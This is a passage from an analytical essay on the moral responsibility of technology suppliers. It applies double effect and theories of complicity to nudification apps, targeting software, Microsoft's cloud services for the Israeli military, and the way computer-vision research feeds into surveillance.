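| The good does not come from the harm | No, because the fake nudes bring in the money | Yes, unless abuse drives its sales | Arguable, because the militia is paying for help with the killings |
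| The good compensates for the harm | No | Depends on the benefits, the abuse and the safeguards | No |

The app seller intends the nudes as a means of selling subscriptions, even if he would rather nobody felt humiliated. His business plan relies on customers choosing the victims, so the fact that they make that choice does not excuse him.

The editor's maker has an innocent aim, but it can still fail the second condition, which requires avoiding the bad effect if the good effect is possible without it. If a cheap filter would stop most undressing requests and leave ordinary uses alone, the company doesn't need to accept those fake nudes to sell a useful editor. If it omits the filter, it violates the principle even though it intends no harm. If it includes the filter, whether it may sell the editor depends on how the remaining abuse compares with the benefits.

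The militia's supplier, like Foot's merchants, does not intend the killings by Uniacke's test, because it would have everything it wanted if the militia paid in advance and then disbanded. Selling is still plainly wrong, because the benefit of a software sale cannot outweigh a massacre, and the militia's announcement removes most of the uncertainty that might have counted in the supplier's favour. But a ban on software whose principal purpose is harm would not cover this sale, because the software's purpose is to count shoppers. A rule that covered it would have to refer to the customer or to what the supplier knows.

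The verdict on intention changes if the supplier adapts its product. Suppose it retrains the detector to recognise the villagers' traditional dress, and the militia will pay only if the new version finds the villagers. The supplier then gets paid only by making the hunt more effective. This is one reason it mattered whether Google had done custom work for Project Maven or only provided public tools.

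### Can a targeting company intend only identification?

A company that makes targeting software might say that it intends only to identify people and that their deaths are a side effect. If the missile misses and the target survives, the software has still worked. This raises the closeness problem, because the deaths may be too close to the company's aim to count as a side effect.

Foot imagines a party of cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the exit. They have a stick of dynamite. She says it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they meant only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw his death. But she admits that defenders of double effect will have trouble saying how close an effect must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) recounts a harder case from the philosopher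 Jonathan Bennett. A terror bomber needs civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, so his plan would still work if they then came back to life. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) warns that such a narrow reading of intention makes the traditional doctrine "limitlessly permissive".

The targeting company has a better argument than the cavers, because identifying someone does not physically kill him, and an officer can look at the result and decide not to fire. But even though identification and death are separate events, the company's plan may still depend on the death. If the customer will renew the contract only when strikes succeed, the company has a reason to want them to succeed.

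In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tries to avoid the question of closeness by distinguishing direct from indirect agency. An agent acts directly when he deliberately involves people in something to serve his purpose and they are harmed as a result, even if he doesn't need the harm itself. The terror bomber deliberately bombs the civilians to advance his plan, so he acts directly whether he needs them dead or only apparently dead. Quinn thinks such acts need a larger benefit to offset the harm, because the agent presumes that the victim is available for his purposes, but he doesn't think they are always wrong.

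Quinn's idea handles the targeting company well. Its software works by singling people out so that the customer can attack them, which makes the targets part of the company's plan even if their deaths are not. The seller of a nudification app likewise needs photographs of women for the app to undress, whatever he feels about their humiliation, while the maker of a general editor needs no victims. A search-and-rescue detector involves the hikers it looks for, but being found does not harm them. Applying the idea to suppliers requires an extra step, since the customer picks the victim. That step seems fair when the product cannot do its advertised job without a victim.

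Fischer and colleagues doubt that Quinn has escaped the problem of closeness. In their counterexample, Jack wants to ask Mary out and would feel awkward with Sam nearby, so he gets Sam out of the library with a false story about music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involves Sam in his plan, and Sam dies as a result, so Jack's agency is direct by Quinn's definition, although he does nothing like what a terror bomber does. If the definition instead required that the harm come from precisely the aspect of the plan that served the agent, the terror bomber could say that the apparent deaths served him and the actual deaths were incidental. Answering him seems to require some idea of closeness again.

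The counterexample does little to help the targeting company, because Jack had no idea that Sam would die, whereas the company knows what its customer does with a target. But Quinn's version has another problem, because someone who kills an attacker in self-defence also deliberately involves him. Self-defence, the case for which Aquinas introduced the distinction, would therefore count as direct agency and need some other justification.

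### Do intentions affect what is permissible?

Some philosophers reject double effect even when it is clear what the agent intends. McMahan (2009) defends the relevance of intention in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, but thinks critics have probably made double effect a minority position among moral philosophers. When he was an editor of the journal *Ethics*, some younger authors dismissed the doctrine in a footnote.

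Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom McMahan quotes, imagines a pilot asking whether he may bomb a military target next to a children's hospital. Suppose we reply that it depends on whether he intends to destroy the target or to kill the children. "What a queer performance this would be!" she writes. She thinks the pilot should look at the facts about the war, not at his own mind. She adds the case of Alfred, who wants his dying wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison but is actually the only cure. Thomson thinks Alfred may surely give it to her, even though he intends to kill her.

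Thomson's objection also applies to suppliers. Two companies could sell identical image editors with identical filters at the same price, while one founder secretly hopes that men will use his to humiliate women. If he does nothing to encourage this, it would be strange to forbid his sales and permit his rival's, since every customer and every potential victim is in the same position whichever company makes the sale.

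In *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon argues that intention can seem to make an act wrong when it doesn't, because we confuse two uses of a principle. We can use it beforehand, to decide what to do, or afterwards, to assess how somebody decided. On his view, killing one patient for organs that would save five is wrong because saving them does not justify an exception to the rule against killing. The surgeon's intention reveals a flaw in his reasoning, but does not make the killing wrong. A follower of Scanlon could condemn the nudification app in the same way. Its benefits are too slight to justify the harm its seller can expect, whatever he intends, while a general editor's benefits may be large enough.

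McMahan replies that people who ask whether they may do something have usually not yet formed an intention, so nobody is telling them to look inward for one. A terror bomber who has already decided can still ask whether he may bomb for that reason, and he may not. Alfred may give his wife the medicine, but not with the intention of killing her. McMahan concedes that Alfred's false belief complicates matters, because an act can be permissible given the facts and impermissible given what the agent believes. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that Thomson's objection misunderstands the role of intention in the doctrine, which he reformulates by distinguishing types of act from particular instances of them. More recently, Moschella (2023) defends the doctrine in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

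Another of McMahan's replies is harder for the critics to dismiss. Most non-consequentialists, including Thomson, think that killing is often worse than letting die. If a murderer is about to kill a man, and you could stop him only with a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, you may decline to shoot. But you may not shoot the victim yourself to keep his organs usable for transplants, even though he is about to die anyway and gains nothing from your restraint. Whether an act is permissible here depends on a fact about the agent that makes no difference to the victim. If that is acceptable, critics can't object to double effect on the grounds that intention is also a fact about the agent.

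That reply shows only that intention could matter, not that it does. For most products, the dispute changes little in practice, because software built for abuse usually has few other benefits, so Scanlon's approach and double effect both rule it out. Their conclusions differ for unusual products, such as a phone tracker that a company built for stalkers but that families mostly use to find relatives with dementia. Scanlon's approach could permit the company to keep selling it, while double effect would rule out the sales as long as the company still aimed to serve stalkers.

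### Knobe's chairman

Double effect also requires people to identify intentions without being swayed by whether they approve of the outcome. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, found that people struggle to do this. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story in which a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants only profit. The company goes ahead and the environment suffers. Half the participants, chosen at random, instead read a version with "help" in place of "harm".

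The chairman has the same attitude in both versions, and he would be satisfied in either if the profits came without any effect on the environment. Yet 82 per cent of those who read the harmful version said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read the helpful version said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe repeated the experiment on 42 people with a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent called that effect intentional, compared with 30 per cent when it took them out of danger. Across both experiments, people rated the blame deserved at 4.8 out of 6 on average and the praise deserved at 1.4.

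Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) replicated the result in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*. They put the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a wider gap, 90.5 per cent against 7.5. The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among managers, after adjusting for other characteristics. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, report evidence that people readily attribute agency and responsibility to groups, which matters when the supplier is a company.

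Double effect says the terror bomber's killings are wrong partly because they are intended. But if disapproval makes people call a harm intentional, we may classify those killings as intended partly because we already think them wrong. However, the experiments test the word "intentionally", which people may use more broadly than philosophers use "intend". An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Richard Holton's explanation that people intentionally break a norm if they know they are breaking it, but intentionally comply with one only if they intend to comply. The chairman knowingly violates a norm in one story and happens to satisfy one in the other. If Holton is right, people's answers would be reasonable, and the philosophers' narrower distinction would remain intact.

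The effect is still a practical worry for any law that asks ordinary people to judge purpose, as the reasonable-person test in the British offence on fake intimate images does. Jurors who are angry at a careless company may more readily conclude that its editor was "for" abuse. This is a guess, because Knobe did not ask what products are for. His chairman also said he did not care about the harm, and a company that had spent heavily on filters would make a different impression.

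### What double effect offers a purpose-based restriction

If the principle of double effect is sound, we have a moral reason to treat the seller of a nudification app more severely than the maker of an image editor, even if both products harm the same number of women. The app seller has to keep his product good at producing the harm, and he uses the women in the photographs as material for his business. This answers the complaint that a supplier's aim has no moral importance. It does not excuse the editor's maker, who still owes a justification and reasonable precautions. Double effect would not support a purpose-based ban that left general suppliers with no duties.

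Double effect also supports a ban on tools for abusing people better than it supports Google's 2018 promise, which covered injury to anyone. The principle concerns harms that it would be wrong to intend, such as the death of an innocent person. If soldiers may intentionally shoot enemy soldiers in a just war, double effect gives no reason to object to building a weapon for them.

Another difficulty is that double effect applies to what people do, whereas many purpose-based restrictions apply to products. A police laboratory that copies a nudification app to train a detector has a good aim, but the app's principal purpose has not changed. A rule based only on the product's purpose will forbid the laboratory's copying and permit the sale of shopper-counting software to the militia.

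McMahan's view gives lawmakers only limited support for purpose-based bans. He believes that wrongful intentions make acts impermissible, but also that each of us is mainly responsible for our own intentions and has comparatively little reason to prevent other people's wrongdoing apart from the harm it does. He would save 101 people from accidentally falling off a cliff rather than save 100 from being pushed off by murderers. A legislator regulating software companies is in a similar position. If Parliament had time for only one measure, McMahan's reasoning would favour requiring safeguards in general editing software over banning dedicated apps, provided the safeguards would prevent more fake nudes. The app seller's wrongful aim would still count in favour of the ban, but probably not enough to outweigh many additional victims.

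## The gun trader: when supplying the means is complicity

The company that sold detection software to the militia did not intend any killings, so under the doctrine of double effect the sale was wrong only because its benefits were trivial compared with a massacre. A simpler objection is that the company helped the militia carry out the massacre. Philosophers of complicity try to explain what counts as helping and how much responsibility the helper bears.

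Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, imagines a gun trader who knows that a customer wants a gun to kill a particular person. She does not want anyone to die, but she sells him the gun and he commits the murder. On Kaiserman's reading of English law, she is guilty of murder as an accomplice, even though she did not kill anyone or intend to. An English judge remarked in 1959 that such a seller can be an aider and abettor even if indifferent to whether the victim lives or dies.

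Two changes bring the case closer to software. In the first, the trader knows nothing bad about any particular customer but knows that one buyer in a thousand will kill somebody, which is roughly the position of a company that sells a general image editor. In the second, she sells a gun innocently, learns later that the buyer has killed someone with it, and keeps selling. A company that rents out computing power and then discovers that a customer has been misusing it is in a similar position.

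### What makes the trader an accomplice

Kaiserman doubts that even the first trader should be convicted of murder. Under the law of complicity, it doesn't matter how much someone helped. By the reasoning of various courts, a woman is guilty of theft if she holds the thief's baby while he takes cash from the till, and of murder if she says "oh goody" on hearing of the plan. In a survey in England, nearly 80 per cent of people thought a murder charge inappropriate for those who help or encourage a killing. The law also makes the helper's guilt depend on the killer's. If the trader hands a man a loaded gun and tells him it contains blanks, and he fires it only to frighten someone, he has not committed murder, so she cannot be an accomplice to one. Courts avoid this result by treating the man as her instrument. Kaiserman's most basic objection is that it is wrong to convict people of crimes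 somebody else committed.

He would charge the trader with a new crime of contributing to a death. On his account, several events together cause an effect if they are jointly sufficient for it in the circumstances and no smaller group of them would be. Pulling the trigger was sufficient by itself, assuming the gun worked. The sale was not, because the buyer could have lost the gun or changed his mind, but it was part of a group of events that was sufficient. The killer therefore caused the death, while the trader contributed to causing it and is partially responsible.

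Kaiserman also measures the size of a contribution. He takes the probability of the death given one contributing event, and divides it by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the contributing events. Suppose a second accomplice tells the killer where the victim is hiding. Counting only the two helpers, the trader's share is:

P(death | sale) ÷ [P(death | sale) + P(death | tip-off)]

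If guns are on sale everywhere but only one person knows the victim's hiding place, the sale alone makes the death perhaps 10 per cent likely, because the killer will probably never find his victim. The tip-off alone makes it perhaps 80 per cent likely, because he can easily get a gun. The trader's share is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 per cent. If guns are rare and the victim is easy to find, the numbers swap and her share is about 89 per cent. The percentages are only illustrative, but Kaiserman makes the same comparison. He thinks two people can each be fully responsible for one death, so he does not treat responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide up. The trader's responsibility also depends on how freely she acted and on her state of mind. Intending a harm is worse than knowing it will happen, which is worse than ignoring a risk of it.

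Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, agrees that an accomplice must contribute causally. The killer, as the principal wrongdoer, causes the death directly, while the trader contributes by affecting what the killer does. If the killer loses the trader's gun on the way and stabs the victim instead, neither Gardner nor Kaiserman would call her an accomplice to the killing, although selling the gun was still wrong. Gardner also thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can be complicity, because everyone has reason to care about wrongs, whoever commits them. He limits this claim by noting that most of us are better placed to prevent our own wrongs than other people's.

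Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, drops the causal requirement and holds that people who take part in a wrong are accountable for it even if their part made no difference. *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* classifies Gardner's account of complicity as based on causal contribution and Kutz's as based on intentional participation. Kutz and Kaiserman disagree about an American case from 1894, in which four brothers rode to the next town to kill a man, and another man, Tally, stopped a telegraph operator from sending a warning. Nobody could prove that the telegram would have saved the victim. Kutz thinks that Tally's help was redundant, and therefore not a cause of the death, but that he was complicit anyway. Kaiserman replies that Tally took away a chance of escape, so his help was not redundant. Kaiserman seems right about Tally, but Kutz's principle would still cover cases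 in which the help really added nothing.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a more detailed scheme in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, sets out their minimum conditions. The helper must act voluntarily and contribute causally to the wrong. She must also have known, or be someone who should have known, that the other person was doing wrong and that her act would contribute. Anyone who meets these conditions has done something wrong to some degree, though it may be justified overall. A summary titled *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for how much blame she deserves:

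blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on what the trader knew and how voluntarily she acted, and badness is how bad the principal wrong was. Contribution depends on factors like how essential her act was, how close it came to the harm and whether she could have reversed it. A trader who only wants the money scores zero for shared purpose, but the first half of the formula still gives her some blame. If she also wanted the victim dead, she would deserve more. If the buyer forced her to sell at gunpoint, both her responsibility and her blame would be zero. If the formula is roughly right, a bad aim makes a supplier's complicity worse, but she can be seriously complicit without one, and a rule based only on purpose will not cover that case.

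The same summary applies the scheme to perception software. A researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm contributes to later harms but may not be to blame for them. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals, meaning they commit the wrong together with the regime.

John Forge, in his chapter for Rappert and Selgelid, rejects the view, which he attributes to the Oxford philosophers John Mackie, Peter Strawson and John Austin, that people are responsible only for what they intend. He argues that scientists are also responsible for what they foresee and what they should have foreseen. What someone should have foreseen depends on their role. If a railway guard forgets to check the carriage doors and a passenger falls out, the guard is to blame, but another passenger who failed to notice the open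 door is not. Forge thinks scientists have a comparable duty to look ahead because their work affects so many people. It seems reasonable to say the same of a gun dealer, though Forge doesn't discuss one.

On Forge's view, conduct can be irresponsible even if it leads to no harm. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published nuclear data before the Second World War, although his colleague Leo Szilard had urged him not to. The data were wrong and German scientists apparently took no interest, but Forge still calls the publication irresponsible. Gardner and Kaiserman would call Joliot-Curie an accomplice only if the publication had contributed to a harm.

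### The verdicts on the three traders

Most of the verdicts below apply these principles to cases that their authors did not discuss.

| Account | She knows this buyer's plan | She knows one buyer in a thousand will kill | She learns of a killing and keeps selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Complicit, since she helps the killer and has no justification | Complicit in the killings that follow unless she can justify the trade | Must justify later sales in the light of what she has learned |
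| Kutz | Complicit if selling the gun counts as taking part in the murder | Probably not complicit, because she joins no one's project | No change, unless she starts working with killers |
| Lepora and Goodin | Complicit and largely responsible, even without a shared purpose | Complicit to a lesser degree, because she knows less | More to blame for later killings, because she knows more |
| Kaiserman | Knowingly contributes to the death | May contribute just as much to a death, but is less culpable | More culpable if the news made later deaths more likely in her eyes |
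| Forge | Answers for a death she foresaw | Answers for deaths she foresaw or should have foreseen | Can no longer say that she did not foresee misuse |

The trader who knows the plan is a hard case for Kutz. Almost everyone would blame her, but she has no interest in whether the murder succeeds, so it is hard to argue that she takes part in it. The causal accounts can explain her blame more easily. Kutz's approach works better for members of an organisation, such as one of fifty engineers on a surveillance system that the other forty-nine could have finished alone.

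News that a buyer has killed someone affects what the trader may do next, but it does not make her guilty of that killing if she had no reason to suspect the buyer. If the killer comes back for ammunition, she is in the position of the trader who knows her customer's plan. If the next customer is a stranger, the news may add nothing to what she already knew about the general risk. But if she learns that the killer bought a particular model because an extremist website recommended it, she has a reason to be careful with the next person who asks for it.

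The trader may also learn of the buyer's plan after the sale but before the murder. *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* argues that a person can be complicit by staying silent when she has a duty to speak, even if speaking would have changed nothing. One of its examples is a board member who knows of his company's serious wrongdoing and does not tell his colleagues, the regulator or the press. On this view, the trader would be complicit if the buyer boasted to her about his plan and she said nothing. The argument leaves open exactly when people have such a duty. Gardner could often reach the same verdict by treating her silence as a failure to prevent the killing, but only if speaking up might have prevented it.

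### "Someone else would have sold it"

This defence partly succeeds under Kaiserman's formula, since a sale contributes less where guns are easy to get. Lepora and Goodin also give it some weight. They distinguish an essential contribution, without which the wrong would not have happened, from a potentially essential one, which would have mattered if events had gone a little differently. If the first assassin hits the target, a back-up assassin's contribution is only potentially essential. The back-up still contributes, as does a trader with competitors, but both contributions count for less.

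Under Kaiserman's discount, a trader who sells to a known murderer contributes less if every other trader in town would also sell to him, because guns are then easy for him to get. It seems wrong for her to benefit from her competitors' lack of scruples. Kaiserman can reply that she is no less culpable, because she knew just as much about the plan. He could also exclude her competitors' willingness to do wrong from the background conditions, but he would need a reason to do so.

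Katz gives a case that makes the defence look weak as a complete excuse. Ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, and all the rocks hit him at once, though ten would have been enough to kill him. No single rock was necessary, but it would be odd to say that nobody contributed to his death. Katz concludes that people can help cause a wrong without affecting whether it happens.

Gardner rejects the usual form of the defence that a competitor would have filled the order. Even if an arms dealer adds no weapons to the world overall, he makes his own deals and has to justify them. He can cite his competitor's deals as a justification only if he trades in order to prevent them, and most dealers trade to make money. A software company could honestly make the argument if it took a police contract to include privacy protections that its rival would have left out, but it would still have to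 show that this reason was good enough.

Kutz rejects the defence that a competitor would have made the sale anyway, because on his account a participant can be complicit without making a difference to the outcome. Forge does not discuss this defence directly, but he thinks that only preventing harm can justify research with harmful uses. Taking an order from an equally harmful competitor does not prevent any harm.

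### "The buyer chose freely"

A traditional legal principle seems to help the trader. If someone makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to do harm, his act breaks the chain of causation between the harm and what others did earlier. Kaiserman gives the example of a man who lights the fuse of a bomb outside a house. The wind puts it out, and a passing arsonist relights it. The first man is not guilty of murder, although nobody would have died if he hadn't left the bomb there.

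Kaiserman explains the principle by asking whether the first person left the second with any reasonable alternative. If I threaten to kill you unless you injure someone, you have no reasonable alternative, so I have caused the injury through you. If I hand you a knife and you decide to use it, I haven't caused the injury through you, because you could reasonably have chosen not to. On this reading, the buyer's free choice shows that the trader did not cause the death by herself, but it doesn't rule out that she contributed to it, and she is still partially responsible.

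Gardner makes a similar point about a man who hires a hitman. The hitman can change his mind, but causally that is no different from a change in the wind after someone has thrown a ball. The hitman is the killer because he did the killing, not because he acted freely, and on Gardner's view only one of the two can be the killer. The client is still responsible for getting him to kill.

None of the other accounts treats the user's free choice as a complete defence for the supplier either. Kutz writes about responsibility for wrongs that other responsible people commit, so he expects those people to choose freely. Lepora and Goodin give more weight to the last contribution before the harm, so they blame the supplier less than the user but do not excuse the supplier. Forge says that providing the means to harm is different from harming, and that a separate argument is needed to show it is wrong.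 He thinks there is such an argument for weapons research.

The defence is stronger as a point about prediction. People who choose freely are hard to predict, so a supplier often cannot tell what a customer will do. This helps a trader who knows only the general risk, but not one whose customer has told her his plan.

### Knowing about one buyer and knowing about thousands

A gun trader who knows that one buyer plans to kill can refuse him and still serve everyone else. If she knows only that one buyer in a thousand will kill, the only sure way to avoid arming a killer is to close the shop, which would also deny guns to 999 people who want them for other reasons. Their reasons may justify the trade as a whole, but they can't justify a sale to a known killer, because refusing him doesn't affect the other buyers. Specific knowledge seems to matter so much mainly because it lets the trader refuse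 the killer without turning anyone else away.

Forge would allow the trader fewer justifications than most people would. He thinks a good use of a dangerous thing counts in its favour only if it prevents harm, so the trader could cite protecting livestock from wolves but not target shooting. By the same test, improving holiday photographs would not count in favour of an image editor, which seems too strict for consumer products.

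As the number of customers grows, the trader becomes more certain that she will arm a killer. With a thousand buyers, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of killing, the probability that at least one will kill is about 63 per cent. With ten thousand, it is more than 99.99 per cent, and she should expect about ten killers. At that point she seems to have moved, in Kaiserman's ranking, from ignoring a risk to knowing about a harm.

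But she is certain only about her business as a whole. The chance that any one customer will kill is still one in a thousand. It would be strange if size alone made her more culpable for each sale, because she could then reduce her guilt by splitting the business into ten thousand companies that each sold one gun, even though the same number of people would die. Selling more guns does increase the total harm she must justify, but it also increases the benefits to honest customers.

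A trader's size matters morally mainly because a large trader can do more to identify dangerous buyers. A system for checking buyers may be unaffordable for a shop with fifty customers but cost pennies per sale for one with a million. A large trader also has enough records to notice patterns, and might find that one in twenty people who buy a certain combination of items goes on to kill. Refusing that group would inconvenience far fewer honest customers than closing the shop. Statistical knowledge can therefore become gradually more specific, but even the most specific evidence leaves some doubt, since a customer who announces a murder might be joking. None of these accounts gives a probability at which the trader must stop selling.

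A customer's complicity can seem to disappear when the seller is large. Katz compares a woman who buys a dress made by enslaved children from a small stall with one who buys a similar dress from a national chain. The stallholder might notice a lost sale, but the chain would not. Katz argues that the second customer still contributes very slightly to the chain's wrongdoing. Her share is small because about a million people contribute to the same wrong. A supplier with a million customers can't minimize her share this way, because her customers commit separate wrongs, and selling to more people does not reduce her contribution to any one wrong.

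### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A cloud-computing company, unlike a gun trader who has handed over the gun, can stop supplying a customer when it learns something new. Microsoft faced that decision in 2025. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it was providing Israel's defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud storage and computing, and AI services including translation. It said that, after press reports and complaints from employees, it had interviewed dozens of staff, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

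Microsoft's terms required human oversight and access controls, and forbade customers to use its cloud or AI services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, that ban would rule out much of what an army does in a war, so it gave a defence ministry little guidance.

On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, had used Azure in a system that, as Amnesty International describes it, collected, stored, replayed and analysed millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a formal review led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

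Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story. The evidence concerned the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands, according to his *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International noted that it still supplied the ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes.

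This was a use restriction. A ban on technology whose principal purpose is surveillance would not have covered Azure, which companies use for many things, including payroll and video games. But Smith also stated a broader principle, that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians", which makes no exception for a supplier who doesn't know about the surveillance. If the Guardian's account is correct, Microsoft had been breaking this principle without realising it.

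On the accounts of Forge and of Lepora and Goodin, it matters whether Microsoft should have realised. Smith said that Microsoft does not read its customers' files, and that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not see because of these privacy commitments. The commitments are useful, since few hospitals or law firms would want a cloud provider that read their files. But Microsoft's investigators found their evidence without reading any customer files, using the company's own financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. Microsoft could probably have discovered some of this sooner. In its defence, records are much easier to search after a precise allegation, and unusually heavy use of storage does not by itself reveal what the customer is storing.

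Microsoft had been warned earlier. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance* reports that the Associated Press investigated the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products in February, and that a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests. Microsoft was therefore in a different position from a trader who knows only an average rate for all customers, because it knew who the customer was and had heard specific concerns about it, even if it did not yet know about the phone calls. After 6 August it knew what to look for, but it took another 50 days to disable the services. Some of the accounts would excuse that delay as time spent checking an allegation, provided that Microsoft needed that long.

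By then Unit 8200 had probably moved the data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* excerpts a Guardian report that the unit appeared to have moved it out of the country within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment. If the sources were right, Microsoft's decision may have done little to protect the people whose calls the unit had recorded. On Kaiserman's account, the availability of another host would make Microsoft's earlier contribution smaller. Gardner would say that Microsoft still had to answer for its own services and could not justify them by pointing to Amazon, unless it had kept the contract to limit the surveillance.

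Microsoft ended its inquiry in June 2026 and promised stronger checks before it signs contracts related to national security, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* adds that the company will periodically review whether customers are following its rules, especially in high-risk conflict zones, and give employees more ways to raise concerns, including anonymously. These measures should give Microsoft more specific knowledge sooner, and will make it harder for the company to say that it could not have known. How much Microsoft learns will depend largely on what reviewers can find in billing records and staff reports, since its privacy commitments still limit their access to what customers store.

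## Computer-vision research and its use in surveillance

Microsoft could cut off the Israeli military's cloud storage because it was still running the service. A researcher who publishes a method for finding people in photographs has no service to cut off, and may never learn who adopted the method. Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, spreads largely through papers, free code and shared image collections. A researcher may honestly say that her purpose is safer cars. A rule based on purpose will then not restrict her, even if police forces and armies build on her work.

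### How software finds and follows people

A system that follows someone through video has to detect people, track them from frame to frame, and recognise them when they reappear.

*Deep learning-enabled medical computer vision* defines detection as working out both what is in an image and where it is. A popular detector called YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", does both in a single pass. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes the third version, which divides the image into grids of cells at three scales. For each cell, the network outputs 85 numbers for each of three boxes that might contain an object. Four set the box's position and size, one estimates whether it contains anything, and the other 80 score the kinds of object the network has learned, such as "person" or "zebra".

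The network makes each box by adjusting a standard one:

box centre = cell position + σ(x)

box width = standard width × e^w

Here x and w are outputs of the network, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which keeps the centre of the box inside its cell. If the standard width is 116 pixels and w is 0.2, the box is about 142 pixels wide. The vertical position and the height work the same way. The network learns from pictures in which people have already drawn the right boxes. YOLOv3 could process a small image in 22 milliseconds, which is fast enough for live video.

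Tracking links the boxes in one frame to those in the next. A simple tracker predicts where each box will move and picks the new box that overlaps most with the prediction. This produces a path labelled with a number, such as "person 14", rather than a name.

The path ends when person 14 walks out of view. For re-identification, a second network turns each cropped picture of a person into a list of numbers. Its developers train it so that pictures of the same person give similar lists, even when they come from different cameras. When somebody appears on another camera, the system looks for the closest stored list. Clothes and build may be enough for a match. Face recognition works similarly, and an operator with a labelled photograph can attach a name. *Knowledge Development Trajectories of Intelligent Video Surveillance Domain* (Huang, Chen and Su, 2024) describes how commercial surveillance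 systems combine these parts, joining many cameras in a network and analysing the video automatically.

This arithmetic is the same whatever the boxes are used for. A carmaker connects the detector to the brakes, and a police force connects it to an alarm. A hospital can train one on scans to find signs of disease. In Ukraine, developers put object detection on drones, where it runs on small, cheap chips and can lock on to targets up to 2 km away, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that Ukrainian forces already use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets.

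Some of the components are closer to surveillance than others, though. A car's vision system has to detect a pedestrian ahead but doesn't have to identify them. Re-identification is mainly useful for finding out where a particular person went, although the user may be a football coach or a shop trying not to count the same visitor twice. It is therefore easier to argue about the purpose of a re-identification paper than of a detection paper.

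### The patents that cite vision papers

In 2025 Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a *Nature* study of how much computer-vision research feeds into surveillance. According to the press release in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they analysed more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, one of the field's main meetings, and more than 23,000 patents citing them.

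Kalluri explained the method in 404 Media's *How the "Surveillance AI Pipeline" Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, when the study was still a preprint. She and her colleagues read 100 papers and 100 patents citing them, and coded these by hand. For the rest, they used software to search for surveillance words from a list they had drawn up. In the hand-coded sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people. The preprint, which covered fewer patents, gave 68 per cent as the share that specifically extracted data about bodies and body parts. Only 1 per cent dealt exclusively with things other than humans. The number of papers leading to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and MIT as the institutions producing the most of this research.

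A sample of 100 is large enough here, since chance would seldom move the 90 per cent by more than about seven points. But the papers in the sample were all cited by the patents in it, so the figure may not hold for papers that inventors did not find useful. The category of data about people is also broad enough to include a pedestrian detector in a car's emergency brake, so 90 per cent is not the share of papers that aid surveillance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed a narrower category of algorithms, such as face recognition, that could be used to surveil individuals or groups. It warned that only a small segment of vision research may relate to any particular concern.

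The fivefold rise is in absolute numbers, so some of it must come from the conference's substantial growth over those decades. The study's analysis of language is better evidence of a change in direction. It found that papers moved from fairly generic work in the 1990s to a focus on humans and their behaviour in the 2010s.

Patents are also an uncertain guide to use. A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention, but the owner may never build it. Lawyers often list many applications to make a patent as broad as possible, so a search for surveillance words can pick up products that nobody planned. The search can also miss real uses, because armies keep some inventions secret and a police contractor can run free detection code without patenting anything.

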